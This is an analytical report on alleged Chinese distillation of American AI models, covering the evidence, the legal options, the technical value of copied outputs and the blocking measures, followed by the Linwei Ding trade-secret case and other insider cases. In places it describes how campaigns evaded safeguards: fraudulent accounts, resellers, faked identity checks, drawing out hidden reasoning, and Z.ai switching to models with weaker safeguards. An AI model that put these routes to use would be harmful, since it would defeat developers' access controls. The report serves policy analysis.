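The agencies' boldest claim is that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategy, which they infer from the "sheer scale" and sophistication of the campaigns. Scale shows that the companies found the outputs worth having, but not what their models would have been like without them. Anthropic's count for DeepSeek was small. In the spring, *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which favours sanctions, conceded that the public record did not yet show how central distillation was to any particular developer. The advisory groups all six companies together without separately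 measuring how much each depends on distillation.

The agencies are more careful about the Chinese government's role, saying that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". If they use "likely" in the standard sense for intelligence analysts, it means a probability of 55–80%. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that this means awareness, not direction. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* describes the practice as "tacitly encouraged but not directed" by leaders in Beijing.

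Showing that the Chinese government knew about the alleged copying means little without showing when it found out. It has almost certainly known of the allegations since April 2026, when the United States complained formally to Beijing. Knowledge in 2024 would be more revealing, and orders or payments would be evidence that the government directed the copying. A government that knows of a practice and does nothing may approve of it, or it may not want to police its companies' compliance with an American competitor's terms of service.

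### Checking the advisory's dates

The agencies list 12 American models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. Most of them did not exist when R1 came out. The table compares the release dates of ten with those of DeepSeek's models, including the later versions of V3 and R1:

| American model on the list | Public release | First DeepSeek release it could have fed |
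|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | V3 (December 2024), then R1 (20 January 2025) |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | V3, then R1 |
| Claude 3.7 | 24 February 2025 | V3-0324 (24 March 2025) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | April 2025 | R1-0528 (28 May 2025) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | R1-0528 in theory, more plausibly V3.1 (21 August 2025) |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | V3.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | V3.1, with 16 days to spare |
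| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | V3.1, with 14 days to spare |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | V3.2 (1 December 2025) |

OpenAI did not use the other two names, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano". The first could mean GPT-4o mini (July 2024) or GPT-4.1 mini (April 2025), and the second is presumably GPT-4.1 nano (also April 2025). So at least nine of the 12 entries cannot have contributed to the original R1 or the original V3.

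Later versions of V3 could explain all nine, since DeepSeek kept the V3 name through 2025 and V3.2 came out late enough to draw on every model listed. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out at the end of September, so either DeepSeek's extraction continued well past "mid-2025" or that entry is wrong. The passage on MiniMax has a similar problem. It lists Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, as a source for MiniMax's M2, released on 27 October. MiniMax released an update, M2.1, in December. The agencies probably use one name for a whole series of models.

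These mistakes weaken the case about R1, the model that caused the original alarm, though they don't undermine the broader charge that DeepSeek copied American models at some point. Of the listed models, only OpenAI's are old enough for their outputs to have been used to train R1, so the Claude entries are not evidence about R1 as first released. The agencies also say that DeepSeek sought reasoning capabilities, but their list omits o1, the OpenAI reasoning model to which R1 was widely compared.

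Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model that anyone can use without a fraudulent account. The agencies' main claim about Moonshot is that it used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. This is possible, but Moonshot had little time to do it. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July, 37 days later. Moonshot could have used Fable 5's answers in the last stages of training, but it could hardly have used them to build the whole model.

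The agencies also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data DeepSeek extracted. DeepSeek's own technical report on V3 says the figure covers only the official training of the model and excludes earlier research and experiments.

### Replies from China

China's embassy in Washington called the April accusations "pure slander" (Uren, 2026, *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*). China's Ministry of Commerce gave a fuller answer on 27 July, after the charge against Moonshot. Its spokesperson said that the accusations "lack any actual evidence", have no legal basis and apply a double standard, and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, without naming any (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States*, 2026).

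The complaint about evidence was fair in the case of Kimi K3, since Kratsios had offered none in public, but not in the case of Anthropic's February announcement, which the ministry did not answer in detail.

The ministry also argued that Chinese models appear too soon after American ones for copying to explain them. Mahmood uses the same gap to argue the opposite, saying that independent work would be very unlikely to keep Chinese models so consistently a few months behind. Neither argument is strong. A copier can work quickly, as MiniMax's 24-hour switch shows, and published research can also help a rival keep pace. The gap has also not been very consistent, since Epoch AI, whose data Mahmood uses, found that it ranged from four to 14 months.

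The companies have said very little. None of the six responded to requests for comment on the September advisory, according to The Next Web, and Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters in June. Their silence does not prove the charge, but it leaves Anthropic's account of the traffic largely uncontested.

Chinese scholars have made a better case than the ministry. The Fudan analysis, published in May, accepts that distillation can be a shortcut but argues that it cannot replace deeper innovation, citing DeepSeek's designs for handling long documents and cutting running costs. This is a good point, because a model's answers do not reveal its architecture. It counts against the statement that distillation is the core of DeepSeek's work, but not against the charge that DeepSeek used distillation.

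The same analysis notes that American academics trained two early chatbots, Alpaca and Vicuna, on outputs from OpenAI's models. But those were research projects, and their makers said openly where the training data came from. Its other example is Composer 2, a coding model that the American company Cursor built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Cursor did not mention this at first, but Moonshot had published the model's weights for others to build on, so this differs from using false accounts to reach a closed model.

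How American companies got their own training data is also disputed. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books, and Elon Musk responded to its February announcement by accusing it of stealing training data "at massive scale". This may affect how much sympathy Anthropic deserves, but it is irrelevant to whether the Chinese companies copied Claude.

### Breach of contract or theft

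The clearest legal wrong is breach of contract. The American companies' terms forbid customers to use outputs to train competing models, and Anthropic's also bar access from China. It is unsettled whether distillation is legally theft. *The Case for Imposing Costs* describes whether extracted outputs count as trade secrets as a novel question. A company that sells answers to the public will have difficulty arguing that those answers are secret. It has a better argument about the reasoning it hides from customers, which some of the Chinese requests were designed to draw out.

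How the copiers got access may be easier to prosecute. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits unauthorised access to computers, and *The Case for Imposing Costs* suggests that it may fit the use of fraudulent accounts better than trade-secret law does, though any defendants in China would be hard to bring to court. In 2025, Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, recommended that Congress create new tools to criminalise intentional distillation that violates terms of service. His recommendation suggests that existing law does not clearly make it a crime.

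Export controls do not cover this kind of copying. *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes Kevin Wolf, a former Commerce Department official, as saying that "querying it through an API is not exporting the model." The government can still put a company on the Entity List, which restricts its access to American technology, without proving theft. Officials need only "reasonable cause to believe" that the company acts against national security or foreign policy interests. A bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced in April 2026 would require a public list of companies that extract American models and authorise sanctions against them.

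### What the accusers stand to gain

The American developers want protection from cheaper competitors, and Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public when it accused Alibaba. Jay Ritter, an expert on share listings, told Osmonbekov that the dispute could make Anthropic look strategically important or make investors doubt its future profits, and he expected the doubts to matter more. The share sale therefore seems an unlikely motive for inventing the accusation, which implies that Anthropic's product is cheap to copy.

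Anthropic's interest in export policy is a better reason for caution. It had long supported controls on chip exports to China, and rapid Chinese progress made those controls look ineffective. In its February announcement, Anthropic argued that this progress depended "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, and that taking them at scale required advanced chips. On that view, the controls are working and should be tightened. Anthropic therefore had a reason to emphasize how much copying contributed to Chinese progress, although its usage records cannot measure that contribution.

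## How much copied outputs help a Chinese developer

Several Chinese companies very likely trained their models on the outputs of American ones, but that does not show they gained much. Only the companies could compare a current model with a version trained without those outputs, and they have apparently not published such a comparison. Evidence suggests that copying saves a developer time and money in the later stages of training but cannot replace its own chips or reinforcement learning. American agencies made a stronger claim in September 2026, when they called distillation the core of these companies' strategy.

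### Where copied answers can enter training

Developers train a modern model in three main stages. In pretraining, the model gains its command of language and most of its knowledge by learning to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains it to reproduce good answers to a much smaller set of prompts. Finally, in reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts at problems with checkable answers.

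Copied answers are most easily used in fine-tuning, where an answer from Claude can replace one that a human expert would have written. Many developers also add worked reasoning near the end of pretraining, a step they call midtraining, and copied answers can be used there too. They are less useful for the bulk of pretraining, which needs far more text. A teacher model could also help at that stage if the student trained on the teacher's full output probabilities. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) compares a small model pretrained in the ordinary way with the same model pretrained this way under each of 24 teachers. Even some teachers weaker than the student improved it. But a developer copying Claude or ChatGPT doesn't have those models' full probabilities.

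Reinforcement learning is the hardest stage to copy. It changes how likely a model is to write particular attempts at a problem, so the model in training has to write those attempts itself. Another model can still write the problems or grade the attempts. Anthropic said that one aim of the Chinese campaigns was to generate tens of thousands of such problems. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, warns that a copier can also ask a strong model to explain how it grades, and then train on the explanation.

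Copied answers also help with reinforcement learning, which has no success to reinforce if every attempt at a problem fails. Suppose a model makes 64 attempts at each problem. If it solves a hard problem once in 10,000 tries on average, the chance that at least one of the 64 succeeds is 0.6%. If fine-tuning on copied solutions raises its success rate to one in 100, that chance rises to 47%.

### From exchanges to tokens

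Nathan Lambert, who worked on the American open model Olmo 3, estimated how much material was copied in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (Interconnects, February 2026). Anthropic had just attributed 16.4 million exchanges to MiniMax and Moonshot. Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives roughly 150 to 400 billion tokens. Olmo 3's fine-tuning set had 20 billion, and Lambert thought a set ten times larger would be very reasonable. By his estimate, the two companies had enough data to "meaningfully improve" the later stages of training. DeepSeek, with 150,000 exchanges, had too little to matter.

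The figure for DeepSeek is now out of date. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) attributes over 12.1 million exchanges to DeepSeek in 14 days of July and over 151 million to Alibaba between May and July. The table converts these counts into tokens at Lambert's two rates and at a much lower rate that fits the totals in the agencies' advisory.

| Exchanges | At 1,000 tokens each | At 10,000 | At 25,000 |
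|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax and Moonshot, reported in February: 16.4 million | 16 billion | 164 billion | 410 billion |
| DeepSeek, 14 days in July: 12.1 million | 12 billion | 121 billion | 303 billion |
| Alibaba, May to July: 151 million | 151 billion | 1.5 trillion | 3.8 trillion |

DeepSeek needed only about 4 billion tokens to pass on the reasoning of its R1 model to several smaller models, according to Epoch AI. Even at the lowest rate, DeepSeek's two weeks of traffic in July come to three times that. Pretraining takes far more tokens, and DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion for V3. Alibaba's total at the highest rate would be about a quarter of the V3 figure, and the other totals in the table are at most about a tenth of it.

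The amount of usable training text was probably smaller than these totals. A coding agent typically resends much of the earlier conversation with each request, so a simple count includes the same text many times. Some exchanges also had purposes other than training. Anthropic says that DeepSeek and Moonshot secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers, and that Moonshot kept at least some of these for training. Even so, the companies very likely had enough material for fine-tuning.

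### The case for a modest benefit

Lambert doubted in February that copying was crucial even for MiniMax and Moonshot. Most of the computation in reinforcement learning goes into generating attempts at the training tasks, and a developer has to generate those with its own model. Lambert also pointed out that training on a strong model's answers sometimes makes the model being trained worse, so using them well is itself a research problem.

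In *The distillation panic*, published in Interconnects in May, Lambert objected to the term "distillation attack". Academics and small companies rely on distillation, and Elon Musk had testified that his company xAI "partly" distilled OpenAI's models. Lambert would call the Chinese companies' conduct "jailbreaking" or "abuse", because the offence is getting around a service's limits. Lambert wanted American companies to be able to stop the abuse, but worried that a law against all distillation would hurt American researchers, especially if it cut them off from Chinese open-weight models.

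In August, Lambert responded to the technology analyst Ben Thompson, who had said that distillation was taking place during reinforcement learning and becoming more important. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert argued that using the strongest American models as graders would cost too much and bring little benefit. Lambert wrote that distillation helps mainly in fine-tuning, with sets of around a million prompts, and probably helps most when a developer enters a new field. Lambert's example is a physics benchmark on which American models are far ahead. Developers still have much work to do after fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning now accounts for a larger share of a model's performance. Lambert also thought Claude Fable 5 came out too late to have influenced Kimi K3, contrary to the White House's charge.

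Despite its title, the August piece does not measure how much developers gain from copying. It gives an informed judgement, made before Anthropic published its larger counts, that copying matters less than it used to.

DeepSeek's R1-Zero offers some support for the emphasis on reinforcement learning, because it improved at mathematics without worked examples to start from. A developer that lost access to American models could also have its own model write many answers, keep the correct ones and fine-tune on those. That would take more compute but provide the same kind of start. After that, progress is often limited by the supply of varied problems and reliable ways to check answers, which copied answers do not provide.

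The investor Kevin Xu, who visited most of the leading Chinese laboratories in 2026, argues in the newsletter Interconnected that Chinese companies copy outputs because they lack good data. American developers buy worked solutions from specialist firms that pay engineers and consultants to write them. China has no comparable industry, and one team told Xu's group that the local suppliers it had tried were poor. The shortage most affects independent developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Alibaba, Xiaomi, ByteDance and Tencent have data from their other businesses, so Xu expects them to need copying much less. He thinks that if the United States stopped the copying, the independents would suffer a temporary setback while a Chinese data industry developed.

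Xu supported this division by noting that Anthropic had not caught the large companies. Anthropic has since accused both Alibaba and Xiaomi, and Alibaba's count is the highest of all. Xu may still be right that Alibaba could manage without Claude, but Alibaba evidently went to great trouble to get Claude's answers.

### The case for a large benefit

People who think the benefit is large emphasise the American model's reasoning, which companies mostly hide. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, based on Chinese papers from 2024 to 2026, calls reasoning the most expensive capability to build and describes distillation as "essential" to the rise of Chinese models. The Chinese papers are good evidence of what researchers were trying to do, but they cannot show how much of a commercial model's ability came from distillation. Lambert agrees that the reasoning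 is valuable, saying copied answers would be very hard to train on without it.

In July, the lawyer Bahrad Sokhansanj wrote in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (2026) that there was no evidence of anyone obtaining a model's full hidden reasoning. But in September, Anthropic reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had recovered reasoning it had meant to keep hidden, and that Alibaba had got Claude to write out its reasoning in its replies. Anthropic also said that in its own research, fewer exchanges than these companies collected produced "significant uplift", and that the gains carried over to subjects the copied text barely mentioned. It did not say how large the gains were.

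Copying can also save a developer time, even if it doesn't raise the model's final score. If a developer could reach a certain level in nine months alone or six with copied answers, copying would cut its lag behind the American leader by three months. Chinese developers would still gain this time even if, as some argue, they could have reached that level by themselves.

Copying may save a lot of money too. Uren (2026) reports in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* that Chinese users can buy access to Claude at 70% to 90% below the official price, because resellers exploit free credits, share subscriptions and sell customers' logs to model developers. Human experts would cost far more. Copying can also substitute for compute, since the American company's chips generate the text. Lambert also makes this point, and thinks getting around a ban on using a model is far easier than smuggling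 tens of thousands of chips.

Epoch AI has estimated how much compute distillation saves. The smaller models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 reached scores on a science test that would otherwise have taken several times more pretraining compute. On a mathematics test, the saving was a hundredfold or more. Epoch thinks such single-subject results overstate the benefit. Across a broad range of abilities, it tentatively estimates a several-fold saving, which would not fully make up for having a tenth of a competitor's compute. A threefold saving, for instance, would let a developer with a tenth of the compute perform like one with three tenths.

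American models also helped some of these companies in ways that a count of copied answers doesn't include. Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude to develop its training infrastructure and reinforcement learning environments, and that Z.ai used Claude to write tasks and judge answers. In August, Lambert described the known uses of this kind as very small. Newer evidence shows a wider variety of uses, but nobody has measured how much they contributed.

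### Experiments with the same base model

Controlled experiments can separate the effect of a teacher model from everything else a developer does, at least for small models. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) trained several base models on the same mathematics questions. They trained one version of each on a teacher's written solutions, which is called distillation, and another through reinforcement learning. For models with up to 3 billion weights, they also tried distillation followed by reinforcement learning. They then averaged the scores on three mathematics tests.

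Reinforcement learning alone beat distillation alone for every model but one, and combining them worked best. Distillation did more than reinforcement learning to raise how often a model got at least one answer right in many attempts. It seems to widen the range of problems that a model can sometimes solve, and reinforcement learning then makes the model solve them more reliably. On this evidence, Lambert is right that copying is no substitute for reinforcement learning, but a company that does both gains more than it could from reinforcement learning alone.

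The researchers acknowledge that earlier studies disagree about which method is better by itself. They tested only mathematics, and their models were far smaller than Kimi K3 or DeepSeek V4.

Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) tested the value of written reasoning from American models in *The Distillation Game*. They fine-tuned a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B, either on questions with only the answers or on the reasoning that three commercial models show to customers.

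| Training material | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MATH (competition mathematics) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and answers only | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash reasoning | 51.8% | 12.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 reasoning | 53.6% | 16.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini reasoning | 54.8% | 14.8% |

The reasoning made a very large difference on the easier test, school mathematics, while on the harder one it added between one and five percentage points over the bare answers. The starting score of 0.8% in school mathematics is so low that part of the gain may come from learning to set out an answer in the expected form. A strong Chinese base model could already do this, so the gain is a poor guide to how much copying would help it.

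Anthropic's test is closer to the disputed case. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes how the company fine-tuned base models on transcripts of real use, with and without its defences. When the transcripts included only summaries of Claude's reasoning, the gain dropped clearly in coding and hacking, while the results in biology were mixed. This supports the view that much of the value lies in the reasoning. Anthropic treats about 10,000 transcripts as the minimum for a successful attack. The reported campaigns were far larger, even allowing for the many exchanges one transcript can contain. But fine-tuning a base model does not show how much of the advantage would remain over a competitor that had put the same effort into reinforcement learning.

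A stronger teacher does not always produce a better student, either. *Proximity over Strength in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a method in which the student writes its own attempts and the teacher scores each token. Replacing the teacher with either of two stronger models lowered the student's score. This method also needs the teacher's probabilities, but the result fits Lambert's experience that the best teacher is often a smaller, less obvious model.

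Together, these experiments make it likely that copying gave the Chinese companies a real advantage in fine-tuning and a better start in reinforcement learning. Confidence in that judgement is moderate. There is no sound basis for expressing the advantage in months.

### Blocking, sanctions and chip controls

American companies can try to block the copying themselves. Anthropic now links suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them, asks some users to prove their identity and shows summaries in place of Claude's full reasoning. One of its cases suggests such measures can work. Z.ai tried to use Claude Fable 5 to improve its own model's hacking skills, but gave up because Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. Its staff then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, whose safeguards they considered weaker. A defence at one company may therefore mostly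 move the copying elsewhere.

Uren doubts that blocking can succeed on a large scale. The resellers also serve students, programmers and hobbyists, so they would stay in business even if no AI company bought their logs. When a service requires proof of identity, the resellers fake the documents or recruit people in poor countries to pass the check in person. Uren thinks sanctions on particular companies are more promising, but they depend on the wider relationship with China. In June 2026, Reuters reported that the US government had held off blacklisting more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, to avoid raising tensions.

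Sokhansanj would target fraudulent access rather than distillation itself. The government could help American companies share information about false accounts without breaking competition law, and prosecute people who keep evading bans. Sokhansanj opposes new property rights in a model's outputs, which would also protect the leading companies from American competitors. Sokhansanj wants the government's testing centre, CAISI, to study how much distillation contributes to dangerous abilities before any stronger measures are taken, as this could replace much of the guesswork in the dispute.

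Lambert expects restrictions on chips to achieve far more than restrictions on distillation. Chips are physical goods, and reinforcement learning needs a lot of them. Epoch also treats compute as the main limit on Chinese developers. But a company short of chips has more reason to rely on an American model for some of its work, so tighter chip controls would probably make copying more attractive, even if they slowed Chinese progress overall.

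Xu has suggested that letting some copying continue might serve the United States better, because a company that relies on copied answers may never learn the techniques it would need to take the lead. But the Chinese companies also do their own reinforcement learning and publish original research, which weakens the argument. Xu admits that a resourceful company can overtake the developer it copies.

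### Ben Thompson's proposal

In a passage quoted by Willison (2026) in *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*, Thompson proposes a law that would declare collecting data to train models fair use under copyright law and bar terms of service that forbid distillation, at least for American customers. The leading companies would gain protection from lawsuits over their own training data, and in return other American developers could learn from their models. Marginal Revolution's *Words of wisdom on Chinese AI and our responses* (2026) quotes the principle behind the proposal: "Let the frontier labs win by being better". Thompson thinks distillation is nearly impossible to stop, so the present rules mainly hold back the developers who obey them.

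Legal limits on using other models' outputs do handicap American developers. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that the American company Thinking Machines used text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning its model, Inkling. This was legal because Kimi's weights are open, whereas Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms would have forbidden using their models' text this way.

Thompson's proposed law would do nothing to reduce Chinese copying. It might even make some copying unnecessary, since Chinese developers could download American open-weight models that had legally learned from Claude or GPT. The leading companies would also lose some of the return on their research, and could respond by hiding more of their models' reasoning or withholding their best models from other developers. These drawbacks are easier to accept if trying to block copying is as hopeless as Thompson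 believes, but Z.ai's failure with Fable suggests that it is not entirely hopeless, at least for a single sensitive subject.

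## The conviction of a Google engineer and other insider cases

An employee can directly take details of the chips and software used to train a model, while copying the model's answers reveals little about them. The best-documented example is Linwei Ding, a software engineer who copied more than 1,000 confidential files from Google. In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding of stealing trade secrets and of economic espionage, which means stealing them while intending or knowing that this will benefit a foreign government. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, wrote in *Justice Department Marks First Successful Prosecution of Chinese AI-Related Economic Espionage* (2026) that Ding had stolen the technology "on behalf of the Chinese government". In August, the trial judge threw out every economic espionage conviction for lack of evidence, but the theft convictions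 still stand.

### What Ding took

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on software for its AI data centres. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), Ding pasted text from internal documents into the Notes app on a company laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. This helped him avoid immediate detection. He did this for about a year, starting in May 2022. Prosecutors later put the total at 1,255 documents and roughly 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*.

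The files described Google's own AI chips, the machines that hold them and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. They would help someone build a data centre for training models. They did not include a trained model, so nobody could have used them to run Google's AI.

Within a month of the first uploads, a young Beijing company called Rongshu offered to make Ding its chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. Ding then spent almost five months in China, joining meetings to raise money for Rongshu. By May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, to develop software for managing large groups of AI chips. An affiliate of MiraclePlus, a Chinese programme for startups, funded Zhisuan in return for a 7% stake. In November, Ding pitched Zhisuan to investors in Beijing. A Zhisuan document said of Google's computing platform, "we just need to replicate and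 upgrade it". Ding did not tell Google about either company.

Google noticed a problem in December 2023, when Ding uploaded more files while in China. He told an investigator that he had uploaded them to keep a record of his work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Six days later, he booked a one-way flight to Beijing. Google then learned of the investor event, searched his past network activity and found the earlier uploads. Its cameras also showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge to make him appear to be in the office. The FBI searched Ding's home on 6 January 2024, the day before his flight.

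### The two offences

Both offences come from the Economic Espionage Act of 1996. For theft of trade secrets, prosecutors must prove that the defendant knowingly took a secret to benefit anyone other than its owner, including the defendant, and intended or knew that this would injure the owner. Each count of trade secret theft carries up to ten years in prison.

To convict someone of economic espionage, prosecutors must prove that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, its agent or its "instrumentality", such as a company the government controls. The maximum prison sentence rises to 15 years.

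In June 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that economic espionage does not require a foreign government to have sponsored or coordinated the theft, Courthouse News reported. The defendant also need not have handed over the secrets. So even if the espionage convictions had survived, they would not have shown that Beijing ordered the theft or received anything from it.

Chhabria let the espionage charges go to trial partly because of a Zhisuan memo about working with public universities and local governments. But he doubted that Ding wanted to benefit China rather than profit from an opportunity it offered, according to PYMNTS. He had also said that he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*.

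### From the verdict to the acquittal

At trial, Ding's lawyers argued that the files were not trade secrets and that he had never used them, passed them on or tried to sell them. They described the copies as personal notes on his work. The Wire China reported that prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had forwarded the secrets to anyone. On 29 January 2026, after three hours of deliberation, the jury convicted him on all 14 counts, seven for each offence.

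The espionage convictions then ran into a problem of timing:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2022 to spring 2023 | Ding uploads Google's files to a personal account |
| By May 2023 | Ding founds Zhisuan |
| November 2023 | A Zhisuan presentation cites Chinese government policy on AI |
| December 2023 | Ding applies to a Shanghai talent programme, a Zhisuan memo plans sales to government agencies and universities, and Ding downloads the files to his own laptop |

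A thief must have the required intent at the time of the theft. The evidence about government customers dated from autumn 2023, months after the main uploads. Prosecutors argued that the jury could infer a plan going back to 2022, and that the December download was part of the same crime. At a hearing in June 2026, Chhabria called it a "real stretch" to find that Ding had meant to benefit a Chinese government body when he uploaded the files in spring 2023. He also said that prosecutors had never told the jury that the download was itself a theft.

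Later that month, Chhabria upheld the theft convictions. He cited "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). On 20 August he acquitted Ding of economic espionage, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported.

The judge also found no indication that Ding's colleagues in China had government ties, or that Ding meant to give the secrets to anyone in the government. According to the order, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), even the evidence from late 2023 "merely suggested" that he wanted "to make money off the Chinese government".

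On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). The loss of the espionage counts does not fully explain such a short sentence. The US Department of Justice announced that Chenguang Gong, an engineer who took more than 3,600 files from a California company, received 46 months after pleading guilty to a single count of theft. The files he took included technology for detecting nuclear missile launches.

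Ding is appealing his conviction. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that the State Department has sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three related investment entities. The law it used allows sanctions, without a trial, on foreigners who take part in or benefit from a significant theft of trade secrets. None of the five entities was a defendant in Ding's trial.

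### What China gained

No public evidence shows that the Chinese government asked Ding to take the files. The FBI seized his devices and searched his accounts, and prosecutors had every reason to show the jury any orders or payments they found. Beijing therefore probably did not direct the theft.

A benefit to some Chinese company is harder to rule out, since Ding had the first files for over 19 months before the FBI search. But according to a defence filing summarised by MLex (2026), the judge found that he had never used them to build a product and seemed incapable of getting his startup going. No public evidence links the files to any working Chinese system. The chip designs would also have been hard to use without access to an advanced factory.

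*From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (Tromblay, 2025), published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, describes such cases as part of a system. It cites Chinese programmes that recruit foreign experts, and insiders at General Electric and Coca-Cola who tried to steal secrets for Chinese entities. A 2017 Chinese law also obliges all organisations to help with intelligence work, so if Zhisuan had succeeded, the government could have demanded its information.

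That is a good reason to take commercial theft seriously. But Tromblay then assumes that any technology a Chinese entity receives will support China's military power. A government's ability to demand a secret is not evidence that it did so. Ding's case would also be a poor example of a coordinated system. Chhabria called his theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

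### Approaches to AI staff

Ding seems to have acted on his own initiative. Foreign intelligence services may also seek out AI staff, but the public evidence for this comes mostly from anonymous sources. The New York Times published the fullest account on 2 December 2026, based on court records and more than 20 interviews. According to IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026), the newspaper reported that spies were targeting AI companies more often and more aggressively. It named Russia, Persian Gulf states and corporate competitors as threats alongside China.

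In one example reported by IANS, an unnamed Google engineer said that a woman approached him at a New York gym, claimed to come from a town near his own and later suggested lunch near his hotel. He reported her and later heard that she was most likely a spy. A second person confirmed his account. Neither his account nor the confirmation, as IANS reports them, identifies a country.

The only figure for the trend at an AI company is an estimate by one member of Google's security team that suspected "honey traps", or attempts at seduction by spies, had nearly doubled in a year. The number of suspected cases can rise because staff become more watchful, and the new advice that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all gave employees in 2026 would itself produce more reports. That advice ranged from avoiding strangers at industry events to not drinking alone in hotel bars.

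Former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology, according to *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Their warning is worth hearing because of their experience, but it concerns the agencies' response and does not show how many AI employees have helped China.

The Times also reported, citing six people, that the Trump administration had disbanded the Disruptive Technology Strike Force, which the Justice and Commerce departments set up in 2023 to fight technology theft. The strike force had brought 25 criminal cases by the end of 2024. A White House official responded that the administration had taken "a series of enforcement, counterintelligence and policy actions" to protect American technology. In November 2026, the Justice Department announced a new task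 force on misuse of advanced AI by foreign states and others. It is too early to know whether it will take over the strike force's work.

Another recent insider case has no known connection to China. Prosecutors accuse Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi former OpenAI engineer, of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty to one count of intercepting conversations. Prosecutors have not charged him with acting for any government, but they are still investigating what he meant to do with hundreds of audio files.

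### The China Initiative

American investigators have also suspected many people who turned out not to be spies. In 2018, the Justice Department launched the China Initiative to pursue economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Many of its cases against academics were instead about failing to disclose ties to Chinese institutions.

Anming Hu, a nanotechnology researcher at the University of Tennessee, was the first of these academics to stand trial. The FBI had watched Hu for two years after he refused to spy for the United States, according to Times Higher Education's *China spying case ends as US judge acquits Anming Hu*. Prosecutors charged him with defrauding NASA by hiding his work for a Chinese university. The jury could not agree, and the judge acquitted him in September 2021 (Thomas, 2021, *Judge Acquits Nanotechnologist as Pressure Mounts on DOJ China Initiative*). Some of the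 government's evidence showed that Hu had not tried to hide the work. According to CSET, an FBI agent testified that he did not believe Hu was involved with the Chinese military, yet the agent had given Hu's university a presentation implying guilt.

In January 2022, prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, an engineering professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, after concluding that they could not prove it. By then, MIT Technology Review had counted 77 cases under the China Initiative, only 19 of which included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act. Nearly nine in ten defendants were of Chinese heritage, and about a quarter of all defendants had been convicted. The conviction rate understates the strength of the cases because some defendants were in China, beyond the courts' reach.

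The Justice Department ended the China Initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, the head of its national security division, said he had found no bias in the prosecutions, but that grouping them under one name had created a harmful perception of bias.

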